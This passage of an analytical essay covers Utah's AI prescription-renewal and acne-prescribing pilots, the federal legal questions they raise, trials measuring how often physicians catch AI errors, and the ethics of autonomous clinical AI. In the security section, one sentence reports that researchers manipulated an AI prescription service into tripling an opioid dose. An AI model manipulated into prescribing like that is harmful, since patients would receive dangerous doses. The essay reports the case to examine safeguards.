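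The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued two weeks later, gives the state's fuller answer by comparing the software with how renewals work now. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew medicines for patients they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a prescriber's permission. The memorandum also cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent some of those deaths, though many people stop taking their medicines for reasons that faster renewals would not fix, such as cost.

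The memorandum describes the limits of this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Doctronic's software has only a typed conversation and a dispensing record, and the record does not include recent blood tests, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. Such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The Office nevertheless decided not to require a full medical record. By one estimate, 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people the pilot is meant to help. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and that it note why any decline.

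One of its reasons was that the formulary already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most. The memorandum's own examples seem to contradict this. It mentions kidney tests for people on metformin, liver tests for people on statins, and thyroid tests, yet the formulary includes metformin, several statins and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. Most renewals of these common medicines are probably safe, but some patients will need a test result that the software has not seen.

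The Office proposed tighter rules for riskier medicines. Before renewing apixaban, for instance, the software would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would get 30 days' supply at first, see a physician at around day 90 and have a physician review twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. The Office's later list of changes to the contract includes the removal of butalbital and flecainide and the new count by medication group, but not these rules.

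Other organisations have backed the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported suspension and said there was little independent evidence. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than the product first received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable medicines once the software has proved safe.

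The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, which discusses proposals for new pilots before the Office approves them. The board still cannot veto a pilot, because the Division's director signs the agreements.

### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's pilot, which became part of the programme's expansion in October 2026, goes further than Doctronic's because its software can start a treatment. A renewal follows a clinician's earlier decision that the patient needs the medicine, whereas Nolla's software must itself decide whether the patient has acne, how severe it is and which treatment to use. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's experiment.

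The state has compensated by choosing a condition and medicines that seldom cause serious harm. The software may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order tablets, hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a known reason to avoid the medicine.

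At first, two independent physicians licensed in Utah must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions, whereas Doctronic needs only one. Nolla can apply to switch to weekly review of prescriptions already issued once physicians agree with the software's decisions in at least 95 per cent of cases and the software has missed no "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, across hundreds of cases. Later, physicians will review at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement. A severe adverse event must be reported within 24 hours and returns all prescriptions to advance review.

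The rule on hard stops is strict, but it may be a weaker test than it appears. Suppose physicians review 300 cases and only 20 of those patients have a condition that should stop the prescription. If the software catches all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because only those 20 cases test whether it misses such conditions. The state would learn more by also running the software on a large set of test cases that should all trigger a stop. Even software that caught every test case would not protect a patient who does not know she is pregnant.

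### Whether software can lawfully prescribe

A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026, Gerke, Cohen and Parikh asked whether Doctronic's software is a medical device under federal law, and whether that law allows anything other than a human to prescribe.

Public Citizen cites their article and one by Mello to support the view that autonomous prescribing software is probably a device. The case for this is strong, because after phase one the software could not qualify for the decision-support exemption. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, told Politico that "maybe you could call them devices". Utah says it regulates medical practice and leaves devices to the FDA. But both kinds of regulation can apply to the same act. A surgeon's laser must meet FDA rules even though the state licenses her to operate, and prescribing software could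 likewise be a device even though Utah permits it to prescribe.

The FDA has not intervened so far. In January it declined to comment and said the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to step in, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Its inaction lets the pilot continue but does not make it lawful. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency could keep deferring to the state, as it has over medical marijuana, or could later require authorisation.

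The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows pharmacists to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Doctronic's software has no licence, but Utah says a licensed physician is still the prescriber, because the physician either signs each renewal or sets the protocol that the software follows.

Prescribing by protocol is familiar in medicine, as when nurses give vaccines under a doctor's standing order. The argument works best when the doctor's rule determines the result, as it does for UpDoc's insulin doses. Doctronic's software has to interpret a conversation and judge whether a case is routine, so it makes more of the decision itself. The agreement also weakens Utah's answer because it lets the company use AI to "authorize" renewals. It also protects physicians who only serve as the named prescriber, and they would have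 little need for that protection if they were really making the decision.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would change federal law to count AI as a practitioner if state law authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the technology. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill had evidently not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press reported that federal law still did not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions.

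Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states are preparing bills to license medical AI, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, according to *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, The Insider's Russian summary of the Associated Press report. Utah is considering a licensing model in which software would pass an FDA evaluation and then a "digital residency" under state supervision. By contrast, an Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently in mental health care. A state licence would meet only one of H.R. 238's two conditions. Doctronic would also need FDA authorisation, which no AI chatbot has yet received, according to The Insider.

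## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

To catch the error in the lisinopril example, a physician needs the patient's own answers, time to read them, enough knowledge of the drug to see the danger, and the authority to stop the prescription. She also needs a reason to doubt the software, or she may not look closely. Trials from 2025 and 2026 found that doctors often accept AI errors even when they have the time, training and freedom to reject them.

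### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers can easily lose access to independent information. If the software wrongly condenses the conversation to "no interacting medicines" and the physician reads only that line, she will repeat its mistake. Lack of time has a similar effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained over-reliance on machines as a problem of attention. People are especially likely to skip their own check when they have many other things to think about.

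Reviewers' skill also matters. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, with a larger fall of 9.6 points among students. On authority, Gaube and colleagues warn against making someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A radiologist who can comment on an automated report but cannot withdraw it is in that position.

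The hardest condition to meet is that reviewers have a reason to doubt the software, because a good system rarely gives them one. If the software is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 98 times in 100, and in an ordinary week she will see no sign that she has stopped checking.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. A clinician makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Errors of omission are the main danger with software that clears patients.

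### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians they tested had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got error-free recommendations. The other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

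Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. Using the AI was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

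The gap is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the flawed advice lowered performance by about 28 points on the other three. But every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and does not show whether the second group would have done better with none. An error rate of one in two is also far higher than any hospital would accept. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but they would give doctors less reason to be suspicious.

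Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that an AI made by itself. Their system, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers with their sources and could change theirs. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

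In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 65 per cent of these, which Chanda and colleagues take as evidence that they did not simply defer to CORA. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and a doctor who already finds a wrong answer plausible may read its sources more generously. The numbers are also small. Even so, some of these physicians became more convinced of a wrong answer after reviewing the basis for it. This raises doubts about the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, which depends on a professional being able to review the basis of each recommendation.

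Explanations also have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them pictures of what the AI had relied on did not remove the effect.

Wrong advice rarely causes direct harm when the advice is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 displayed predictions, or 2.3 per cent. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have made some of the same mistakes unaided.

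Earlier research found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct AI suggestions, which built their trust. The suggestions were then wrong for 12 of the next 40 mammograms. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

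### The doctor, the AI and the pair

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of whether a doctor and a language model together do better than either alone, which is possible even if doctors miss many errors. Physicians with access to GPT-4 did not do significantly better than physicians with the usual resources, and GPT-4 alone outscored both groups.

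One possible explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use the tool. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), therefore tested doctors on the same cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, then the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 American doctors scored 75 per cent with the usual resources, 82 per cent when they answered before seeing the AI's view, and 85 per cent when they saw the AI's view first.

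The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, but that figure comes from only 30 responses, and the difference from doctors using the AI was not statistically significant. The trial therefore does not show whether the doctors made the AI's results better or worse. The main benefit was that doctors had fewer very low scores when they used the AI.

CORA did better alone than with a doctor. The published counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 per cent), while the physicians' final answers were right in 608 (82.6 per cent). The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong, about a third. But they were wrong in 67 of the 644 that it got right, mostly because the physicians stuck to their own first answer.

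A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, most of them outside medicine, similarly found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Wilson and colleagues recount that combining the two tended to lower performance when the AI was better than the human and raise it when the AI was not.

A physician and an AI together can outperform the better of the two only if someone can tell which to believe in a given case. CORA was right in 78 per cent of the cases where it and the physician disagreed and one of them was right. The physician would therefore score well by always deferring to CORA. To do better, she would have to recognise the 22 per cent of cases in which she was right, and her confidence is a poor guide because she was also confident in some of her mistakes.

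Doctors can add more when they know something the AI does not. A physician at the bedside may notice that a patient looks much sicker than his test results suggest. Clinicians' opinions can also improve the AI's answer. *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports a 2025 study of complex cases in which Lam and colleagues found that models ranked diagnoses better when they had the pooled views of several clinicians.

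Some comparisons between AI and doctors also put the doctors at a disadvantage. Medical Economics describes a test in which a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases. The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors can normally consult on a difficult case.

Written cases differ from ward work in ways that could favour either the AI or the doctor. In a written case, someone has already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts, and Everett and colleagues note that language models may benefit from having trained on similar material. On a ward, the AI may receive an incomplete record, while the doctor can ask the patient another question. But ward doctors also deal with interruptions, waiting patients and frequent alerts, whereas the volunteers in these trials had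 a quiet hour and knew they were being studied. The trials also used older models than those now on sale. Catch rates from vignette trials are therefore a weak basis for predicting catch rates on a ward.

### How review can add errors

Whether review helps depends on how many errors reviewers add as well as how many they remove. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them (2 per cent) wrong. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, which removes 120, but also wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct outputs, which adds 98. That leaves 178 errors, so reviewing 10,000 cases has reduced the total by 22.

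If the AI's error rate is e, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs, then reviewing N cases removes a net N × [ec − (1 − e)f] errors.

| AI error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors removed | Errors added | Net result per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 120 | 98 | 22 fewer |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62 fewer |
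| 2% | 40% | 1% | 80 | 98 | 18 more |
| 2% | 60% | 0.5% | 120 | 49 | 71 fewer |
| 2% | 60% | 2% | 120 | 196 | 76 more |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 60 | 99 | 39 more |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 300 | 95 | 205 fewer |

If the AI errs in 2 per cent of cases and the reviewer overrides 1 per cent of its correct outputs, she has to catch more than 49 per cent of the errors to do more good than harm. If the AI's error rate then falls to 1 per cent, the same reviewer could do net harm, because she has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to override by mistake.

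The physicians in the CORA study caught 34 per cent of the AI's errors and ended up wrong in 10 per cent of the cases it got right. Those rates would make review harmful at any error rate in the table. They probably overstate the problem, because the physicians were revising their own exam answers. A reviewer who starts from the AI's output is likely to override it less often, though she may also catch fewer of its errors.

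The calculation gives every error equal weight, although some medical errors do more harm than others. If the 120 errors removed were missed cancers and the 98 added were unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want the review. They might not if the added errors included cancelled referrals that patients needed. Hospitals therefore need to know what kinds of errors reviewers remove and add, as well as how many.

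### Whether AI use erodes skill

A reviewer's catch rate may also change over time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI to find polyps at the end of 2021. The software marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

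The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

Other changes might explain the drop in the detection rate. The study used past records and had no comparison centres without AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, they could adjust only for what the records contained, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. The numbers of advanced adenomas and cancers found did not fall significantly.

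In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That was lower than the same centres' rate without AI a few months before. Either the doctors' own searching had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or something else about the patients or the clinics had changed.

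*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a longer study, found no decline in detection without AI. It compared 4,712 matched patients over three years, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. Both studies were observational, and this one covered a single centre, so neither is conclusive. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and the Polish doctors may instead have become less attentive on days when the software was off.

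Either explanation would weaken human review. If the catch rate of the reviewer in the calculation fell in the same proportion as the Polish detection rate, it would drop from 60 to about 47 per cent. She would then remove 95 errors and add 98. The software's accuracy would be unchanged, so a hospital that monitored only the software would not detect the decline.

Mitchell and colleagues connect this problem to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when the machine fails. New doctors could be even worse off, because they might never acquire the skill their seniors risk losing.

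### Ways to improve review

One remedy is for doctors to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became noticeably more likely to defer to it, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. With the doctor's independent judgement on record, someone else can also examine any disagreement with the AI.

The trial by Everett and colleagues complicates the advice to answer before seeing the AI's view. Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. Deferring to the AI improves accuracy when it is mostly right, and the researchers did not plant errors to test what happens when it is wrong. Answering first may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary cases but protect against mistakes when the AI fails.

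The doctor's answer can also sway the AI. In the same trial, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3 per cent of sampled cases when the AI went first, but in 48 per cent when it had already seen the doctor's answer. The AI had been instructed to disregard the doctor's view. A second opinion is independent only if the doctor and the AI each answer without seeing the other's work.

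A randomised trial gives some support for warning physicians about doubtful answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown as a red-to-green traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who didn't see this information, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

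The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The rating also comes from AI, so if all three models share the main system's mistake, the doctor sees a green light on a wrong answer. The experience with CORA's citations suggests she would then be less likely to resist it.

A hospital could go further and send people only the cases the software marks as uncertain. Suppose it marks 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. The same reviewer would remove 72 errors and add about 9, a net gain of 63 instead of 22, while reading a tenth as many cases. But nobody would review the other 80 errors, which would probably include the lisinopril renewal. How well this routing works depends on how accurately the software estimates its uncertainty, which someone has to test separately.

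Hospitals can measure how well reviewers catch errors by mixing cases with known errors into the reviewers' queues, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of fake weapons. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. Including cases known to be correct would show how often she wrongly overrides the AI. Doctronic's agreement rates measure neither. The trials with planted errors show that the method can measure reviewers, but not that it keeps them alert. Hospitals would also need to keep planted results out of patients' records.

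In a 2025 Google study, a "guardrailed" version of the company's medical chatbot AMIE took patients' histories by text but could not give individual medical advice. It drafted a note, a diagnosis and a plan, and a primary care physician later edited them and decided what to tell the patient. In simulated consultations with actors, the resulting decisions were rated higher than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other physicians did the interview under the same restrictions.

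This arrangement keeps the physician involved and gives her time to think. But like Doctronic's reviewers, she depends on what the AI asked the patient. The decisions could also have been better because the AI interviewed patients better, so we cannot infer from them how many of its errors physicians would catch.

### Green's criticism of oversight mandates

Such results bear on Ben Green's broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that laws requiring human oversight rest on the assumption that people can do the job, and that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. He also argues that these laws do harm by creating, in a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the results. On this view, a regulator that would have rejected an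 unsafe system may accept it once someone promises that a human will check its output.

Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. He is writing about government, where the overseer may be a caseworker with little training in the relevant science. Doctors usually know more about the decision they are reviewing, and the CORA physicians corrected far more answers than they made worse. But they were using the AI's help to improve their own answers, whereas an oversight mandate relies on doctors to improve the AI's.

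Gaube and colleagues are more constructive than Green. They agree that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control, but they attribute much of this to poor design and want overseers to have enough time, information and power to intervene. They also distinguish goals of increasing difficulty, from taking over when a system fails, to detecting its errors, to the human and system performing better together than either could alone. A hospital might reasonably expect its doctors to meet the first goal without assuming they will meet the last.

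Mitchell and colleagues also want to support overseers with pauses at important decisions, rotation to limit fatigue, and regular practice without the AI. The proposals are sensible, but most still need testing in clinics.

Better design answers Green's first objection only where someone has measured the improvement. It does less to answer his second, because a company or hospital can still blame its reviewer when something goes wrong, whether or not she could have prevented it. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but physicians in the Pakistani trial still followed bad advice after training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

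## The case for and against requiring a human decision

If reviewers sometimes add more errors than they remove, a rule that a clinician must approve every output can make care worse. The main moral argument for autonomy starts from that possibility:

1. Health services owe patients the safest decision available.
2. For some tasks, AI alone is at least as safe as AI with a human reviewer.
3. Requiring review for those tasks therefore harms patients.

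The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. If the AI is exactly as safe alone as with a reviewer, review doesn't harm the patient and only takes up the reviewer's time. The argument needs either a stronger second premise, that the AI is safer alone, or an additional premise, that reviewers would do more good by spending that time on other patients.

### The safest decision available

Taken literally, the first premise would require more than any health service provides. A second radiologist would catch some cancers that the first missed, but hospitals have only one radiologist read most scans because other patients need the radiologists' time. A more modest premise is that a health service should not add avoidable risk without a good reason. This still helps the case for autonomy, because anyone who wants human review where it makes decisions less safe must give another reason for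 it.

Safety is also an incomplete measure. A violinist might reasonably refuse the safer of two drugs because it makes her hands shake. A count of errors on one disease leaves out anything else a doctor would have noticed. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, gives the example of papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve that can be a sign of dangerous pressure in the skull. A doctor may spot it during a routine retinal screen, while software built to find diabetic retinopathy may not report it.

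Support for the second premise is partly a forecast. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that in "cognitive medical functions" AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. Its authors include the chief executive of an AI care company, a venture capitalist and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They expect AI to be ready for such work in perhaps many areas by 2030. The written-case trials in which AI outscored doctors who were using it also support the premise, but they are weak evidence of how AI would perform on ordinary wards.

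In *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024) make the case with an existing tool, Spine AI. Developed by a Singapore team, it assesses MRI scans of the lower back for lumbar stenosis, a narrowing that can press on the nerves. It performed about as well as specialist radiologists. With its help, trainee and general radiologists raised their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, from 0.6 to 0.9, the same as a specialist's. One co-author helped build the tool.

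Muyskens and colleagues propose that AI may decide without a human if it does the task at least as well as a human, an error carries little risk, and automation brings a large gain in wellbeing. Their first condition compares the AI with a human expert. The argument from safety depends on whether the AI does better alone or with an expert, and the Spine AI results don't include that comparison. An AI and an expert who are equally accurate can make different mistakes, so they might do better together than either would alone.

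The savings they cite also come from keeping the radiologist. Reporting a scan took about 10 minutes without the software and about 3 with it. For the roughly 67,000 such scans in Singapore each year, that saves some 7,800 hours, worth up to 780,000 Singapore dollars. Removing the radiologist as well would save at most the remaining 3 minutes a scan, or 3,350 hours a year. That time is still worth saving, but it is less than half of what the software saves with a radiologist in place.

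A system that makes fewer errors overall can still be worse for patients with rare conditions. Suppose a service sees 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have unusual anatomy after earlier surgery. The AI alone gets 99 of the ordinary cases and 30 of the unusual ones wrong, or 129 in all. A reviewer recognises most of the unusual cases but overrides some correct results in ordinary ones, so the errors become 129 ordinary and 10 unusual, or 139 in all. The AI alone is safer on average, but patients with unusual anatomy are three times as likely to get a wrong result as they would be with a reviewer.

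If the service can recognise those 100 patients beforehand, it should send only them to the reviewer, which would reduce the total to 109. If it can't, removing the reviewer prevents errors for 30 ordinary patients but leads to errors for 20 unusual ones, and the average alone does not show that this trade-off is acceptable. There is also the least evidence about the patients who would be worse off, since a trial of 1,000 people will on average include only one with a condition that affects one person in 1,000.

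### When the alternative is no care

Where no clinician is available to review an AI's decisions, the AI only has to do better than delayed care or no care. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for an AI care company, writes in the Los Angeles Times that Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing". He describes patients who run out of essential medicines, and urinary infections that spread to the kidneys because treatment came late. Muyskens and colleagues make the same point about poorer countries, where a scan may wait months for a radiologist or never be read.

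Autonomous AI can fail to help patients even where the alternative is no test at all. A wrong all-clear may leave a patient worse off, because she stops looking for help. A correct diagnosis does little good where nobody can treat the disease, and Muyskens and colleagues accept that automation will not supply missing scanners or surgeons.

Critics can reply that scarcity excuses a poorer standard without justifying it, meaning that adopting the standard is still wrong in the circumstances but those who adopt it are not to blame. This seems too harsh on a rural clinic with a scanner and no radiologist. If software is the best reading the clinic can offer, the clinic is right to use it and needs no excuse. The reply is stronger against a government that could have trained radiologists and chose not to, since the clinic's good use of software does not make up for that choice.

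A shortage of clinicians is a reason to let AI decide on its own only where the shortage is real and only while it lasts. A hospital that dismisses its radiologists to save money cannot use the resulting shortage to justify having AI read scans alone. A regulator who allows autonomous reading because of a shortage should specify the shortage and review the permission when staffing improves. Otherwise, a temporary measure could become a permanent second tier of care.

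### Unusual patients, bad data and opaque systems

In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) examine four arguments against full automation in medicine and give up two of them. One is that AI learns from data that fallible people collected and labelled, so it can never be completely reliable. They concede that this proves little, because doctors are not completely reliable either and some systems already appear more accurate than them.

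They also abandon the argument that medicine is partly an art, with outliers that no system can anticipate. Their example is the first COVID-19 diagnoses in northern Italy in early 2020, which depended on a decision to breach the medical guidelines then in force. They respond that AI can make surprising moves too, citing AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 with a move nobody expected.

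That concession may be too quick. AlphaGo surprised people within the fixed rules of Go, whereas the Italian diagnosis required a doctor to set a rule aside. The autonomous systems regulators have accepted so far follow a narrow task or protocol, which makes them easier to check but also prevents them from doing what that doctor did. Still, the example supports having a doctor who sees the unusual patient and is free to act, which is different from having a doctor approve every ordinary result. It also supports having people watch for changes across many cases, such as a new virus or an altered laboratory test.

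Verdicchio and Perin rely on the argument from security. Malicious software can steal or alter medical data, and an attacker can reverse an AI's answer by changing a few pixels in an image, without a person seeing any difference. Conversational systems have a similar weakness. According to Zikry, researchers manipulated an AI prescription service so that it tripled an opioid dose.

Human approval protects against some of these attacks. A radiologist will see the tumour that the altered pixels hid from the software, but only if they open the image instead of relying on the software's report. If the attacker has removed the tumour from the scan itself, the radiologist will miss it too. A fixed dose limit would stop the tripled opioid dose at least as reliably as a tired physician would. Security is therefore a reason to add checks that do not have the same weaknesses as the system, but only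 some of those checks need a person.

Verdicchio and Perin also base their position on the opacity of these systems. They argue that because patients have to give informed consent, a doctor must understand how and why the system reached its result and be able to explain it. They anticipate the objection that doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing why they work. They answer that in ordinary medicine someone usually has the relevant evidence and can pass it on, whereas a "black box" gives neither doctor nor patient a useful causal explanation.

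The argument applies to opaque systems, whether or not they are autonomous. It mostly doesn't apply to Spine AI, which marks the regions of the scan on which it bases each grade. If a doctor can't tell why the software chose a diagnosis, her approval doesn't explain it any better to the patient. She can help by examining the patient and giving her own reasons. For a test result, she can do that when the patient asks or when the result leads to treatment, without having approved the result first.

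### Values and respect

Better predictions alone cannot settle decisions that depend on what the patient cares about. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* goes further and argues that patients should help interpret the AI's output, as "fellow workers" in the reasoning. The idea comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant. For example, a patient might point out that the breathlessness behind her high cardiac risk score began the day she moved into a damp flat.

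On this view, the patient's part in the decision matters most. A doctor who approves the output without speaking to the patient is formally a human in the loop, but brings in none of the patient's values or knowledge. If this view is right, a conversation with the patient must come before the decision, and for some choices the patient must make the decision herself. Software could conduct part of that conversation, but it would need testing to see whether it can detect that a patient who says "whatever you think best" is frightened.

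Respect for the patient as a person is harder to define. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group, about medical AI. They were cautiously optimistic, but all had concerns, including alienation, lower standards of care and loss of control over their own lives. The sample was small, and the researchers chose it for its range of views, so the study cannot show how common these concerns are.

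Muyskens and colleagues reply that patients rarely meet the radiologist who reads their scan, so replacing her takes little human contact from them. That seems right for radiology but would be wrong for a consultation. Even in a consultation, though, the person who talks with the patient need not be the one who decides. If people mainly want someone to listen and believe them, it is more respectful to have a nurse sit with them and explain a result that software produced than to have a doctor approve their treatment without ever meeting them.

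Some people would insist that a grave decision should come from someone who can understand what it means to go blind or to die. Verdicchio and Perin argue that AI lacks sentience and so cannot be a moral agent, though they use this mainly to show that humans must answer for what it does. As an argument about respect, the lack of sentience matters more for graver decisions, since few people would feel slighted if a machine without feelings measured their spinal canal.

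### Four test cases

The arguments for requiring a human decision apply only weakly to retinal screening for diabetic eye disease. Whether a patient has the disease is a factual question, the patient's values hardly affect the answer, and a specialist examines everyone with a positive result. The test can still miss signs of other diseases, but the clinic can respond without having a doctor approve each result. It can tell patients which disease the test covers, have specialists read a sample of the negative results, and give anyone with new symptoms a person to call.

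However, the screen does not easily meet the condition that errors carry little risk, which fits back pain better than a disease that can cause blindness. Even for lumbar stenosis, errors are riskier than they seem, because Muyskens and colleagues mostly discuss false positives, which a surgeon would catch. If the software misses badly compressed nerves, the patient could suffer lasting damage, and she relies on the clinician who sees her after the scan and knows her symptoms to catch the error.

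The most important question when renewing a statin is whether the patient's circumstances have changed. Most people can take the same statin for years to lower their cholesterol, but now and then a patient starts an antibiotic that interacts with it, develops muscle pain or becomes pregnant. Fixed questions can catch much of this if the patient answers accurately. Refill requests also rarely lead anyone to consider whether the treatment still fits the patient's values. A man of 88 with advanced dementia may gain little from preventing a heart attack ten years from now, and his family may prefer that he take fewer tablets. If software renews the statin every 90 days, nobody may ever ask them. A clinician should therefore reconsider the treatment periodically, perhaps once a year, and be available in between, but need not approve every renewal.

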